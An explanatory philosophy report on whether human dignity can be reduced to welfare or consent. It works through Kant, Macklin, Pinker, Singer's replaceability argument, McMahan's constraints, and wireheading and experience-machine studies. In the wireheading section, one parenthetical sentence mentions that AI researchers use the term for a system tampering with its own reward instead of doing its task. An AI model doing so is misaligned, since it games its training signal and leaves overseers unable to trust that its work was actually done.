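# Protections lost when human dignity is reduced to welfare or consent

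## What dignity is said to protect, and the two principles proposed in its place

On most accounts, human dignity is the worth every person has simply by being a person. The idea has a long history in philosophy and religion, but it owes its present prominence to international law written after the Second World War. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) appeals to it, and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966) states that human rights derive from "the inherent dignity of the human person". Constitutional courts in Germany, South Africa and Hungary reason from it, as do some committees that advise governments on cloning, genetics and the care of the dying.

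People who appeal to dignity do not all mean the same thing by it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Dignity* lists four claims that commonly go with the word in international law: every human being has dignity, nobody can lose it, nobody has to do anything to earn or keep it, and it takes priority when it conflicts with other considerations. None of these is true of dignity in the everyday sense of a composed bearing, which some people have more of than others and anybody can lose. Even the legal sense has two conflicting uses. It is used to empower people, as the ground of rights they can claim against the state, and to constrain them, as the ground for banning certain uses of human beings even when the people concerned are willing.

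Some philosophers and scientists conclude that we should drop the word "dignity" because a more exact principle can express everything sound in talk of it. This report calls that claim the reduction. Its proponents usually propose welfare, meaning how well a life goes for the one who lives it, or consent. Whether either can adequately replace dignity depends on what dignity protected, and most modern discussion of that goes back to Kant.

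### Price and dignity

Immanuel Kant, in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), divided things of worth into those with a price and those with a dignity. A thing has a price if something equivalent can replace it. Skill and hard work have a market price because they serve people's needs, while wit and a lively imagination have an "affective price" because they please without serving any need. A thing has dignity if it has no equivalent. No quantity of priced goods can make up for its loss, and Kant thought that even trying to calculate such a quantity was a sort of assault on it.

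His argument that something must have this standing runs roughly as follows. The objects people want are worth something only because people want them; take away the want and the worth goes too. If all worth were conditional in this way, no moral principle could bind everyone, since any principle would lapse for those who lacked the relevant want. So if there is a binding principle, something must have worth in itself. Kant's candidate was rational nature, the capacity to set ends and choose means to them, which each of us already treats as an end in our own case. Beings without it he called things, and beings with it persons. He then traced their dignity to autonomy, by which he meant the capacity to live under laws that one gives oneself and that could hold for everybody. (Some interpreters deny that Kant had in mind a value that people possess. On their reading, "has dignity" is only another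 way of saying "must be respected". The cases that divide dignity from its replacements come out the same either way.)

Kant drew from this the formula of humanity, that one must treat humanity, in oneself as in anyone else, "always at the same time as end and never merely as means". The word "merely" matters because using someone as a means is not always wrong. Someone who hires a plumber uses him as a means, but the plumber understands the arrangement and has his own ends in it. Kant's example of wrongful use is a lying promise, where the person deceived cannot share the liar's purpose because it is hidden from him. Kant also applied the formula to oneself. He argued that a person who kills himself to escape a burdensome condition uses a person as a means to a bearable state, and that nobody may "maim, corrupt, or kill" the human being in his own person, though he left cases such as amputating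 a limb to save a life for later. He also derived from the formula a duty to further other people's ends, including their happiness, so a Kantian does not object to promoting welfare itself, only to some ways of treating people in order to increase it.

### What people claim for dignity, and who disputes it

In this tradition, dignity is a worth that cannot be exchanged. If a person has no equivalent, no gain elsewhere, however large, makes up for a loss to her. This view rules out justifying what is done to someone on the ground that the gains outweighed the loss. It does not settle what to do when protecting one person means failing another, and it does not forbid hard choices about whom to rescue. A consistent utilitarian, who judges acts by the total welfare they produce, rejects this view outright. The psychologist Steven Pinker also rejects it, arguing instead that people trade their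 dignity away all the time.

A more contentious claim is that people cannot wholly waive their own dignity. A patient who undresses for an examination gives up some privacy, and nobody thinks worse of the doctor, but defenders of the claim deny that consent makes every treatment acceptable. Watt (2020), in *The Dignity of Human Life*, imagines people who volunteer their living but unconscious bodies for surrogate pregnancy, or for surgeons to practise amputations on, and holds that these remain indignities even though the person agreed to them in advance. An article on E-IR, a website on international relations, describes dignity in German constitutional law as something that neither the state nor the person who possesses it may waive. *Human Dignity as a Component of a Long-Lasting and Widespread Conceptual Construct* gives the starkest example, voluntary slavery. If respect for people's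 worth were the same as respect for their autonomy, slavery that someone freely entered would not in itself offend against dignity, and only some libertarians would accept that. Those libertarians are one party to the dispute, and Pinker is closer to them than to Watt, since he objects to third parties judging what others knowingly choose.

The remaining claim is that dignity does not rise or fall with quality of life. Watt distinguishes the value of our lives, which changes as they go better or worse, from a basic moral importance that has no degrees. *Reclaiming human dignity*, an essay on healthcare ethics, argues that suffering, dependency and the loss of self-determination do not change a person's dignity. People who speak of "death with dignity" often mean the opposite, that dementia, incontinence or life on a ventilator takes dignity from the patient. English judges have tried to combine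 elements of both views. *Interrogating the limits of precedent autonomy* quotes the judge Anthony Hayden describing dignity as a value intrinsic to the human condition, and also reports his view that the value of a life should be considered from the patient's own standpoint. The philosopher Suzy Killmister questions who has dignity at all. She defines it as the capacity to uphold one's own principles, so infants lack it, though they still count morally. *Dignity as recognition respect* sets out her position and argues against it that the term can usefully cover beings who are not agents.

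### The case for dropping the word

The best-known attack on the concept of dignity is *Dignity is a useless concept* (Macklin, 2003), a two-page medical journal article by an American medical ethicist. It argued that appeals to dignity in medical ethics are either vague restatements of more precise notions or mere slogans. According to Macklin, people who call for dignity at the end of life want patients to decide for themselves about life-sustaining treatment, which is autonomy. Critics also appeal to the dignity of the newly dead when medical students practise procedures on them, but Macklin argued that a corpse has no autonomy to respect and that the real concern is for the wishes of the living relatives.

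Her example of a slogan was *Human Cloning and Human Dignity*, a report by the President's Council on Bioethics, which advised George W. Bush. Macklin found its use of "dignity" hopelessly vague. She preferred a report on genetics and behaviour from Britain's Nuffield Council on Bioethics. *Human Dignity and Respect for Persons* (Davis, 2008) recounts that the Nuffield Council had at least explained the term. It said a person has dignity as someone whose actions and thoughts deserve respect because she has chosen and organised them from her own point of view. Macklin said this was just autonomy and might as well be called that. She concluded that medical ethics could eliminate dignity "without any loss of content", a phrase the President's Council later quoted in *Human Dignity and Bioethics* (2008).

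Macklin proposed replacing dignity with respect for persons, which for her included the duties to keep patients' confidences and to avoid discrimination and abusive practices, as well as the duty to obtain voluntary, informed consent. The phrase comes from the Belmont Report of 1979, in which a US national commission set out principles for research on human subjects. Davis points out that the commission's principle combines two convictions, that researchers should treat individuals as autonomous agents and that they owe protection to people whose autonomy is diminished. The principle therefore also covers people who cannot consent to anything.

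Macklin's proposal is therefore broader than a bare principle of consent, and a counterexample to that principle need not count against her proposal. She can reply to many such cases that she never meant consent alone. But if an "abusive practice" can be wrong even when the person agreed to it, something other than consent makes it abusive, and Macklin does not explain what in her two pages.

Pinker (2008), in *The Stupidity of Dignity*, took up Macklin's argument when the President's Council answered her with a 555-page volume. He argued that dignity is relative, fungible and harmful. It is relative because what counts as dignified varies with time and place. Leon Kass, the Council's first chairman, thought it shameful to lick an ice-cream cone in public, and Pinker disagreed. Dignity is fungible because people readily trade it for other goods. They climb out of small cars, submit to airport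 searches and undergo colonoscopies, which Pinker took to show that they rank dignity well below health and safety. It is harmful because despots stage displays of it, and censors and religious authorities invoke it to justify repression. He would rely instead on autonomy, with informed consent as its working rule.

*Pinker on Dignity* (2008), a blog reply, accuses Pinker of equivocation, and it is right about his charge that dignity is fungible. Getting out of a small car is undignified in bearing, which has no connection to moral worth. Of his examples, only the security search comes near the moral notion, and the reply observes that people do watch those procedures closely. His charge that dignity is harmful is weak for a similar reason, since despots use whatever moral language is available, including that of freedom. Pinker's other arguments are better. He found that the Council's own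 contributors contradicted one another, saying both that slavery is wrong because it takes away a person's dignity and that nothing done to a person, including slavery, can take it away. A defender can answer that the enslaved person keeps the worth but is denied the treatment it requires, which is how Watt speaks of indignities, but many writers on dignity don't draw that distinction. Pinker's complaint about third parties also holds in any sense of the word. Someone who would forbid a procedure that an adult understands and wants, for the sake of that adult's own dignity, owes an explanation.

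Pinker does not show that autonomy is any clearer than dignity. The theologian Paul Griffiths, in *The Very Autonomous Steven Pinker*, grants that accounts of dignity vary widely but replies that accounts of autonomy vary just as much, since each rests on a disputed picture of what human beings are. The history of the term supports him. Kant's autonomy was submission to a law one could will for everybody, whereas the autonomy of modern medical ethics, as Davis notes, owes more to John Stuart Mill and the freedom to live as one likes so long as one harms no one else. *The death of dignity is greatly exaggerated* (2020) defends dignity more boldly, arguing that its vagueness is itself useful.

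### Welfare, consent, and the two together

"Autonomy" and "respect for persons" are themselves vague, so the reduction is easier to assess in a stricter form. Let W(a) be the total welfare of everyone affected by act a. According to the welfare principle, a is permitted if W(a) is at least as great as W(b) for every available alternative b, and forbidden otherwise. The principle counts people only for the welfare they have, so who gets it and how they get it matter only if they change the total.

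What the principle permits also depends on what welfare is, on which philosophers have three main kinds of theory. Hedonism is the theory that welfare consists only of pleasure and the absence of suffering. According to preference theory, it consists of getting what one wants. Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Suppose a woman's husband and friends despise her but hide it so well that she never suspects. A hedonist must conclude that her life goes no worse for it. A preference theorist will think it goes worse if she wanted real affection. An objective-list theorist who counts friendship as a good will think she has missed something good, whatever she wanted.

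Under the consent principle, what is done to a person is permitted if that person validly consents and wrongs the person otherwise, whatever the effect on total welfare. Valid consent is agreement by someone competent, informed and not coerced. Hayden's formula in the English courts is similar: choice that is "rational, informed and un-coerced". American research scandals, several of which Davis describes, show what these conditions exclude. In the Tuskegee study, which began in 1932, the US Public Health Service followed 399 poor Black men with syphilis and told them they were taking part in an investigation of "bad blood". The men kept coming for free meals, examinations and burial insurance, but they did not know what they had agreed to, and the researchers continued to withhold penicillin after it became the established cure in 1947. At the Willowbrook State School in New York, researchers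 infected children with hepatitis. The children were not competent to agree, and their parents signed when the hepatitis program was the only part of the school still admitting anyone. Whether that pressure amounts to coercion is debatable, and the term is hard to apply in cases of this kind.

All three conditions concern the person's state when she agrees, not what she agrees to or how she came to want it.

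The joint principle permits an act if and only if it passes both tests, meaning that it maximises welfare and has the valid consent of the person it is done to. Passing both must be enough, because someone who adds further prohibitions has not fully replaced dignity. Since the joint principle forbids whatever either test forbids, it is the hardest of the three principles to fault for permitting too much.

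### When a permitted act counts as a loss

A protection is lost when dignity forbids an act that the proposed replacement permits on the same facts. Kant's example of the lying promise is a convenient test. A man borrows money from a rich acquaintance and promises to repay it, knowing he never will. He spends it on dental treatment that spares him months of pain. The lender would have refused had he known, but he soon forgets the loan and never misses the money. Nobody else finds out, and no other choice open to the borrower would have produced as much welfare.

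The promise is wrong under the formula of humanity because the borrower used the lender merely as a means. The welfare principle permits it, so the protection is lost, and switching theories of welfare does little to restore it. On preference theory, the lender loses something because he wanted not to be deceived, but the borrower's relief can outweigh that loss. An objective list may include honest dealing, but that can be outweighed too. The consent principle forbids the promise because the lender agreed on false information, and the joint principle adopts that verdict, so both keep the protection.

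The lie in this case is never discovered. A defender of welfare will want to object that lies are discovered, and that a society of liars soon has no lending. That is true of most lies, and it is a good reason to teach children not to tell them, but it does not address a lie that stays hidden. Holding the facts fixed lets us ask what the principle permits, separately from how often such cases arise.

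When dignity forbids an act that its replacement permits, a protection worth having has been lost only if the prohibition was justified. Suppose the borrower had needed the money for an operation to save his child, and the lender was a miser who would have let the child die. Many people would think the lie justified. If dignity still forbids it, the welfare principle has corrected a mistake, and nobody has lost a protection worth having. Pinker notes that Kass made his name in the 1970s by condemning in vitro fertilisation, which most people now regard as unobjectionable. A principle that permits it is in this respect better than Kass's idea of dignity.

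If the two principles permit an act that dignity forbade, that therefore counts as a loss only if forbidding the act was right, and this has to be judged without assuming either side's theory. A defender of dignity cannot prove the act wrong by saying it violates dignity, since whether dignity should count is the matter in dispute, and a critic cannot prove it harmless by saying that everyone consented or that total welfare rose. Both have to rely on judgment about the particular case, which is fallible and which people do not always share. Similarly, a defender of the reduction who amends a principle to block an ugly result, say by adding a clause against abuse to the principle of consent, has to define abuse without relying on dignity. If the only available account of abuse is that it treats someone as less than a person, the amended principle still depends on the idea of dignity.

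## Painless killing when only welfare counts

Someone who judges acts by total welfare has many reasons to condemn an ordinary murder. Ebert (2016), in *The Wrongness of Killing*, lists the usual harms: the victim's pain and terror, the loss of the good life the victim would otherwise have had, the grief of friends and dependants, fear among people who hear about it, and the killer's remorse and punishment. In almost any real case these outweigh whatever the killer gains, so the welfare principle forbids killing about as firmly as ordinary morality does.

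Most of the items on that list are side effects, which can be absent. Suppose a man with no family or friends lives alone in a cottage outside a village. He enjoys his life and has 40 units of welfare ahead of him. (Nobody can measure welfare this finely. The numbers only make the comparison explicit.) A doctor kills him in his sleep with a drug that leaves no trace, and everyone assumes his heart gave out. He feels nothing, nobody grieves or becomes afraid, and the doctor feels no guilt. If only welfare counts, the one remaining objection to the killing is the loss of the 40 units he would have had.

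In a variation of the case, a couple will have a child only if the cottage falls vacant. The child would have 41 units of welfare, and everybody else would fare the same either way. The doctor cannot house both the man and the child. If she could, sparing him would bring the total to 81, and the welfare principle would forbid killing him. Because she can't, W(spare) = 40 and W(kill) = 41, so the principle permits killing him and forbids sparing him. If the child's life were worth exactly 40, the principle would permit either.

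Replaceability is the claim that creating one being can make up for killing another if the new one fares at least as well. It began as a defence of eating meat. In *Taking Life*, the Australian utilitarian Peter Singer (2011) finds it in the Victorian essayist Leslie Stephen, who thought the pig had more interest than anyone in the demand for bacon, since without that demand there would be no pigs. Singer notes that this does not justify factory farms, where the animals' lives may not be worth living. But he thinks replaceability must be accepted in principle by anyone who holds what he calls the total view, on which we should increase total welfare even by creating new beings to enjoy it. The welfare principle is a version of that view. On the total view, he wrote, it is as if sentient beings were receptacles, and breaking one did not matter so long as its contents could be moved to another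 without spilling. He warned against taking the image too seriously, since pleasure cannot exist without someone to feel it. Still, the image closely resembles Kant's account of price, on which anything that can be replaced by an equivalent has a price.

### The desire to go on living

Singer did not want this result for people, and he tried more than one way to avoid it. *Peter Singer on Why Persons are Irreplaceable* (1995) records that he at first considered applying the total view only to beings that are not self-conscious. Among self-conscious beings, he would have counted only those who already exist or will exist whatever we decide. He dropped this suggestion in the second edition of his book *Practical Ethics*, hoping that preference theory alone could separate the two groups.

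According to the argument from preferences, a person knows that she exists over time and wants things from her future, above all to go on living, so killing her thwarts those desires. A being that is conscious but not self-conscious has no such desires. It falls asleep expecting nothing, and when it wakes it does not know that it existed before. Singer argued that, from the standpoint of its awareness, dying in its sleep and being replaced by a similar being would be no different from waking up. On this view, beings that are not self-conscious are replaceable, while persons are not.

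Singer accepted that the same must hold for human beings with minds at that level. He imagined breeding clones who would never develop beyond the mental age of an infant, keeping them happy, and then killing them painlessly so that their organs could prolong other people's lives. He argued that anyone who defends meat-eating by appeal to replaceability must also accept these organ banks, unless they favour human beings simply because of their species.

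In his review of the first edition, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart pointed out that preference utilitarianism still requires us to maximise the satisfaction of preferences. If other people's preferences can outweigh somebody's desire to live, he asked, "why cannot they be outweighed by new preferences created to take their place?" The child in the cottage will want to live as much as the man did, and her desire will be satisfied, so it could take the place of his.

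### Singer's moral ledger

Singer replied that Hart had failed to distinguish satisfying an existing desire, which is good, from creating a desire and then satisfying it, which is in itself neither good nor bad. We do not make ourselves thirsty just because we have plenty of water. We may take a walk to work up an appetite before a good dinner, but only because we already want the pleasure of eating it. Singer compared an unsatisfied preference to a debit in a ledger. Satisfying the preference cancels the debit but adds no credit. Kazez (2011), in *empty universe*, gives the example of someone who tricks you into craving marshmallows and then supplies them, and doubts that this does you any positive good.

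If the units in the cottage case now measure preferences, creating the child opens a debit of 41, which her good life cancels, for a net result of zero. Killing the man leaves his debit of 40 open for ever. Sparing him therefore ends at 0, while killing and replacing him ends at −40, however good the child's life is. The debit view also explains two common beliefs that are otherwise hard to reconcile, that it is wrong to create a child who will be miserable but not obligatory to create one who will be happy. A miserable child's debits stay open, while a happy child's life only cancels the debits that creating her opened.

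Nobody satisfies every desire, so on the debit view even the best life anyone can hope for ends with a small debit. Singer pointed out that this implies it would have been better if none of us had been born. He compared a universe that never contains any sentient life with one in which several billion people live rich and full lives, and Kazez notes that the debit view ranks the empty one higher. To avoid this, Singer added a second kind of value, which pleasure, love, friendship and knowledge have whether or not anyone wants them. This impersonal value was supposed to make it permissible to have children.

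In *Are animals*, the Oxford philosopher Jeff McMahan (2025) argues against both the debit view and the addition. He begins with Bernard Williams's distinction between conditional and categorical desires. Conditional desires matter only if we are going to stay alive, as is often true of thirst. Categorical desires, such as wanting to finish a book or to see one's children grow up, give a person a reason to stay alive. Satisfying a conditional desire may only remove a lack. But we start life without any desires and acquire the categorical ones later, and if acquiring and fulfilling those only ever brought us back to zero, preferences could never make a life positively good. A plausible preference theory must therefore count fulfilling a new categorical desire as a gain. If it is a gain when an existing person does this, it should also be one when a newly created person does, so Singer's answer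 to Hart fails.

### How many new lives outweigh a killing

Even someone who keeps the debit view faces a problem if impersonal value also counts. Suppose the man's death destroys 40 units of impersonal value and thwarting his desire to live adds another 400 to the loss. A single new child with 41 units would fall far short of making up for the killing. But eleven new lives of 40 units each would match the total loss of 440, and twelve would exceed it. If killing the man would make room for twelve such people, the welfare principle requires the doctor to kill him. If thwarting his desire counted for 4,000 units instead, 102 new lives would be enough. The same reasoning applies to killing more than one person, up to and including replacing all of humanity with beings who fare better.

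To rule out this killing, the man's desire to live would need absolute priority, so that no amount of impersonal value could outweigh it. But every child will have some unfulfilled desires. If desires had absolute priority, no amount of happiness in the child's life could make up for these, and nobody should ever have children. McMahan's dilemma arises because if the joys of a life can compensate for its frustrations at some rate of exchange, then at the same rate enough new joys can compensate for killing someone who wants to live.

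Singer conceded much of this. In replies to readers collected in the National Humanities Center's *Comments on* (2011), he agreed that credits can outweigh debits. He now claimed only that creating a life as good as the old one does not make up for the killing, and he allowed that this leaves open killing one being to make way for another with a much better life. The philosopher R. G. Frey objected there that the desire to live gives insecure protection even if nobody is replaced. If millions of people intensely want someone dead, a preference theorist has to weigh their desires as well. Singer answered that all desires count at the most basic level, even a sadist's. But victims normally suffer far more than sadists would from being stopped, so a sensible society gives sadistic desires no weight in practice. This defence also depends on the victims' suffering being greater in total.

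In *Foreword to the Special Issue of Ethics & Bioethics (in Central Europe)*, Singer (2025) says that McMahan's essay "ably indicates the difficulties" of combining the two kinds of value. Singer had become a hedonist by then, and under hedonism the man's desire to live adds nothing to the 40 units, so the original comparison of 41 with 40 stands. An objective-list theorist can do better by adding autonomy to the list, which Ebert thinks would help explain what is wrong with killing someone who wants to live. But as long as autonomy is one more good in the total, enough new lives outweigh it, just as they outweigh the 400.

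### Victims with less to lose

Another problem is that if killing is wrong because of the welfare it destroys, it is less wrong when there is less to destroy. McMahan (1995), in *Killing and Equality*, calls this view the Harm-Based Account: other things being equal, the wrongness of a killing varies with the harm to the victim. He imagines soldiers entering a village, where one wantonly shoots Young, who is 20, and another shoots Old, who is 90 and may have only weeks to live. Other versions pair Rich with Poor, and Bright, who is clever and cheerful, with Dull, who is slower and prone to depression. One victim in each pair loses far more than the other, yet McMahan thinks most of us regard the two killings as equally wrong, as the law does.

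McMahan considers several ways of explaining this judgment away. One is that we are judging the soldiers, who are equally wicked, rather than their acts. But he still finds the acts equally wrong when the soldier who shoots Young is a sadist and the one who shoots Old is a reluctant conformist. Another is that both killings are so terrible that we overlook the difference between them. A defender of the Harm-Based Account cannot say this, because on that account killing a man with a few weeks left is not terrible. He also considers the objection that most of us would save Young if we could stop only one of the shootings. He agrees that we would, but attributes this to Young's death being the worse outcome. He notes that people might reasonably stop an accidental explosion rather than a terrorist's bomb if the accident would hurt a few more people.

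Intuitions about age are less settled than McMahan suggests. Ebert quotes the philosopher Dale Jamieson, who says many people find it especially bad when a child is struck down with her whole life ahead of her. Fewer people think it less wrong to murder the poor or the gloomy. Ebert also imagines a tourist in Yemen who murders a friendless tea seller. The seller would have enjoyed 10 units of welfare a day for ten more years, so the murder destroys about 36,500 units. Ebert compares this with Rod Stewart's concert for three and a half million people in Rio de Janeiro on New Year's Eve in 1994. If Stewart had cancelled at the last minute and each of them had lost 2 units, the total loss would have been 7 million units. If acts are wrong in proportion to the welfare lost, cancelling the concert would have been almost two hundred times as wrong as the murder.

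People with unhappy futures have less protection, because their deaths can raise total welfare even if nobody replaces them. Richard Henson argued in 1971 that a painless death scores zero, while a remaining life with more suffering than pleasure scores less than zero. L. W. Sumner replied that a utilitarian has to compare every available act, and that it would usually be better to make the unhappy person happy. This reply works in most cases, but it does not help Susan, a woman Ebert describes. She has a few painful months left, no treatment would relieve her, and she wants to live anyway. Ebert grants that her family's grief and the public alarm would nearly always make killing her wrong on balance. He objects that this explains the wrong by its effects on other people, when killing Susan surely wrongs Susan herself. If nobody would grieve or find out, a hedonist has to conclude that her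 doctor should kill her.

Preference theory protects Susan better, since she wants to live. But its defenders usually discount desires that rest on false beliefs, because satisfying them often does people no good. Ebert supposes that Susan clings to life only because a quack has persuaded her that raw food will cure her cancer. Once defenders discount that desire, their theory may again imply that she is better off dead, although she is still asking to live.

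### Three replies on behalf of welfare

R. M. Hare, Singer's mentor at Oxford, gave the reply that utilitarians most often give to cases like these. He distinguished two levels of moral thinking, an idea that first appeared in 1963 and that, according to the profile *Richard M Hare*, he fully developed in *Moral Thinking* (1981). At the intuitive level, we follow simple principles, such as the one against killing, without working out the consequences. At the critical level, we choose those principles by their consequences, and we consult consequences directly when the principles conflict or a case is very unusual. Only someone with superhuman knowledge and no human weakness, whom Hare called an archangel, could safely calculate every time. On this view, the doctor should distrust any calculation that favors murder, because she cannot know that the child will have 41 units or that nobody will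 ever find out. It is better to train doctors who would never think of committing such a murder.

This is sound advice about habits, but it doesn't settle this case, just as it didn't settle the case of the undiscovered lie. At the critical level, the doctor still ought to kill the man. J. J. C. Smart reluctantly accepted such consequences. Utilitarians can add that our intuitions developed in a world full of risk, so we should not trust them about cases where the risk has been removed. That point has some force against the cottage case, which is artificial, but much less against the cases of Old and Susan, whose circumstances are ordinary. Ebert also notes that the welfare principle itself depends on its intuitive appeal, so anyone who sets aside the intuitions against it has to explain why the intuition for it deserves more trust.

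Another reply replaces the principle with a person-affecting view, on which an outcome can be better or worse only by being better or worse for someone who exists anyway. On this view, the child's 41 units do not count, since never existing would not have been worse for her. The doctor destroys 40 units and produces none that count, so the killing is wrong.

An example from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows what the person-affecting view implies. One woman is pregnant, and her child will have a serious disability unless she takes a harmless pill. Another is not yet pregnant and will have a child with the same disability unless she waits three months to conceive. If neither takes the precaution, most people think both have done wrong. But the second woman can tell her child that waiting would have produced someone else, and that a life with the disability is still worth living. On the person-affecting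 view, this is a complete defence. Singer argues that the same defence would excuse a generation that ruined the climate, since a different energy policy would have led different people to meet and have children. McMahan adds a worse implication, which is that on this view only the effects on others could count against creating someone whose whole life would be misery.

McMahan denies that Parfit's example of the women supports replaceability. Each choice in the example leads to the same number of people, whereas replacing someone creates an additional person. He compares saving a 20-year-old, who will then live to 80, with creating someone who will live to 60. Either act yields sixty years of good life, but few people would think we have equally strong reasons to do each. This weakens one argument for replaceability but does not make the person-affecting view acceptable.

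The person-affecting view also protects the man only from being killed for the benefit of people who do not yet exist. Suppose the cottage would go to a neighbour who already exists and would get 41 units of welfare from it. The neighbour's gain counts, so the view again requires the doctor to kill the man.

In *Value Receptacles*, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell thinks critics have misunderstood what utilitarians need to value. He imagines a utilitarian called Connie who has enough antidote for only one of two poisoned people and is as indifferent between them as between a $20 bill and two tens. He agrees that her attitude is badly wrong, and traces it to the assumption that only total welfare has value. In his view, each person's welfare is a separate good that matters for its own sake, so Connie should feel torn and should regret the death of the person she did not save, even if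 she chose correctly.

This is an improvement, and it recovers part of what Kant meant by dignity, since nobody's gain cancels what another person has lost. But separate goods can still outweigh one another. A doctor who accepted Chappell's theory would kill the man for the sake of the extra unit, though he would be sorry for him. Chappell acknowledges that critics may still object to the acts utilitarianism requires. He also proposes an amendment that affects which acts are required, counting the thwarting of someone's plans and projects as an additional evil. That would rule out killing someone to replace him with one slightly happier person, but not to replace him with twelve new people, or however many it took to outweigh the additional evil.

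### McMahan's constraints

McMahan holds that our reason to respect an existing person's interest in living is much stronger than our reason to create someone new, but he recognizes that enough new lives would still outweigh that interest. This is one of his grounds for rejecting every form of utilitarianism. He adds a constraint against killing anyone who has not made themselves liable to attack, which holds even when killing them would produce more good.

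In the 1995 paper, McMahan had suggested a basis for such a prohibition. Much as Watt does, he separated the value of a life from the worth of the person living it. He suggested that killing someone above a certain threshold of mental capacity is wrong chiefly because it fails to respect that person's worth, which is equal in everyone above the threshold. This accounts for Young and Old. But worth in this sense is very close to dignity, so a defender of the reduction who adopted this view would no longer be restating dignity in terms of welfare.

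McMahan's constraint is not absolute, because he believes that no constraint is. In one of his examples, a runaway train will kill hundreds of people unless a bystander diverts it onto a side track where Young is trapped. Diverting it seems permissible, although it would kill an innocent person. McMahan therefore accepts that replacing someone might in principle be permissible in extreme conditions, and thinks it may be enough that it never is in practice. This will not satisfy anyone who holds that dignity can never be traded. A utilitarian may object that a constraint which yields to large enough numbers is just another quantity to be weighed, if a large one. But the strength of McMahan's constraint depends on what kind of being the victim is, so it does not shrink when the victim is old or unhappy, as his 40 units do.

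Protection against killing is weaker for infants on McMahan's view. A newborn has hardly any psychological connection with the person it will become, so it has only a weak interest in its own future, and its moral status is low. In 2025 he accepted that it could be permissible to kill a premature infant whose incurable condition would make its life short and poor, if a healthier child would then exist and both could not live. In 1995 he had put infants below the threshold of respect, while insisting that they lose vastly more by dying than any animal does and that there is a strong case against killing them in normal circumstances. He also admitted a problem with any threshold, which he left unresolved. Children develop gradually, so either their standing jumps at some point for no good reason, or respect comes in degrees and it is worse to kill clever adults than dull ones. Dignity in international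 law belongs to every human being, which avoids this problem, but its defenders must explain what a newborn has that an animal with a similar mind lacks.

### What the consent principle adds

Under the consent principle, the doctor acts wrongly because the man never agreed to die, however many new people his death makes room for. The principle also correctly traces the wrong done to Susan to her own refusal, and it protects Old and Dull as fully as Young and Bright. A critic of dignity can fairly say that consent provides the protection that welfare could not in these cases. The principle is stricter than McMahan's constraint, since Young did not agree to be hit by the train either. But it gives no objection to killing a victim who asks to die, and it is unclear what it implies for infants, who can neither agree nor refuse.

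Taken literally, the joint principle forbids both killing the man and sparing him. Killing him fails the consent test, and sparing him fails the welfare test because it produces 40 units of welfare when 41 were available. The obvious fix is to compare welfare only among acts that pass the consent test, which lets the doctor spare him. Consent then constrains the pursuit of welfare, and all the man's protection comes from consent.

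Neither principle explains why killing him is worse than borrowing his bicycle without asking. He agreed to neither, and the consent principle doesn't rank wrongs by seriousness. The natural fix is to rank them by harm, since killing harms him far more, but then killing Old or Dull is again less serious than killing Young or Bright. All four killings remain forbidden, so strictly speaking no protection is lost. But a court that sentenced murderers by the harm they did would give a lighter sentence to the soldier who shot Old.

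## Wireheading, or pleasure supplied in place of a life

Someone trying to maximise total welfare could override the man in the cottage by killing him, or by making him far happier than he ever asked to be. As the case of the secretly despised wife showed, a hedonist measures welfare only by how a life feels, meaning the pleasure in it minus the suffering. Raising this balance normally requires changing something in the person's life, such as curing an illness or finding him company. Someone who could control his experiences directly could give him the best possible life by a hedonist's standard without making any such change.

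Wireheading means producing pleasure directly in the brain, without the activities that normally cause it. (AI researchers also use the word for a system that tampers with its own reward instead of doing its task.) The idea comes from experiments on rats. Olds and Milner (1954) reported in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* that an electric current in certain parts of the brain acts as a reward. The National Academy of Sciences' *James Olds* (1999) describes how the psychologist James Olds noticed the effect while giving a rat brief shocks through an implanted electrode as it wandered about an open field. The rat kept returning to the place where it had received the last shock.

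In *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, Olds (1958) describes rats that could step on a pedal to send current through an electrode in their brains. A rat whose pedal did nothing pressed it about 25 times in the first hour and five times an hour or less after that. With the electrode in the most effective region, rats pressed up to 7,000 times an hour. One rat kept up more than 2,000 presses an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then started again at the same rate. Olds also made rats cross a grid that shocked their feet to reach the next pedal. Well-fed rats endured far more pain for the current than rats that had gone without food for a day would endure for a meal. But rats with the electrode further forward in the brain slowed down when they had the pedal all day, as if they had had enough.

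These figures measure how hard a rat will work for the current, not necessarily how good the current feels, since an animal can crave something without enjoying it. Olds argued that the pressing was not just a compulsion caused by being shut in a small box, because rats would also learn a maze to reach the pedal. Craving could explain that too. But hedonists value a wire only if it produces real pleasure, so let us assume that it does.

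### The experience machine

An electrode supplies only pleasure. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that also supplies the appearance of a life. You float in a tank while it gives you experiences you have chosen, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, and you come out every two years to choose the next set. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* favors the version Nozick published in 1989, in which you choose for life. Once inside, you don't remember entering. The machine never breaks down, its owners are friendly, and everybody else can have one, so you need not stay out to look after them.

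Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug into the experience machine, and he gave three reasons. We want to do certain things, not only experience doing them. We also want to be a certain sort of person, and someone floating in a tank is neither brave nor kind. And we want contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made. He then imagined another machine that would address the second reason by turning us into whatever sort of person we would like to be. He thought we would be reluctant to use that as well, and *Achievement and Enhancement* connects this reluctance to his worry that such a machine would make things too easy, leaving us no limits to strain against. All these machines disturbed him because they would live our lives for us.

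For about thirty-five years most philosophers thought this refusal refuted hedonism. The refusal does not directly refute it, since most people might value reality and be mistaken. The better argument, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, is that the best explanation for their refusal is that so many people value reality for its own sake because it does make a life better. Several philosophers have since run experiments to look for another explanation.

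### Do people refuse because they value reality?

In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), Weijers put Nozick's 1974 experience machine question to 79 first-year students of marketing and philosophy, and 66 of them (84%) chose reality. But about a third of those who refused the machine gave reasons that contradicted the scenario, such as that the machine might go wrong. Weijers also discounted people who called the machine scary or unnatural. That seems unfair to Nozick, who objected to the machine partly because it is artificial.

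Felipe De Brigard (2010) reversed the question, asking whether people would leave an experience machine if they learned they had been in one all along by mistake. Twenty-four American students read each of three versions, and The Chronicle of Higher Education reported the results. When the story gave no details of real life, 54% chose to leave. When real life meant a maximum-security prison, 13% (three students) did, and when it meant being a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, 50% did. De Brigard concluded that people are attached to the life they already have, whether or not it is real, a tendency psychologists call status quo bias.

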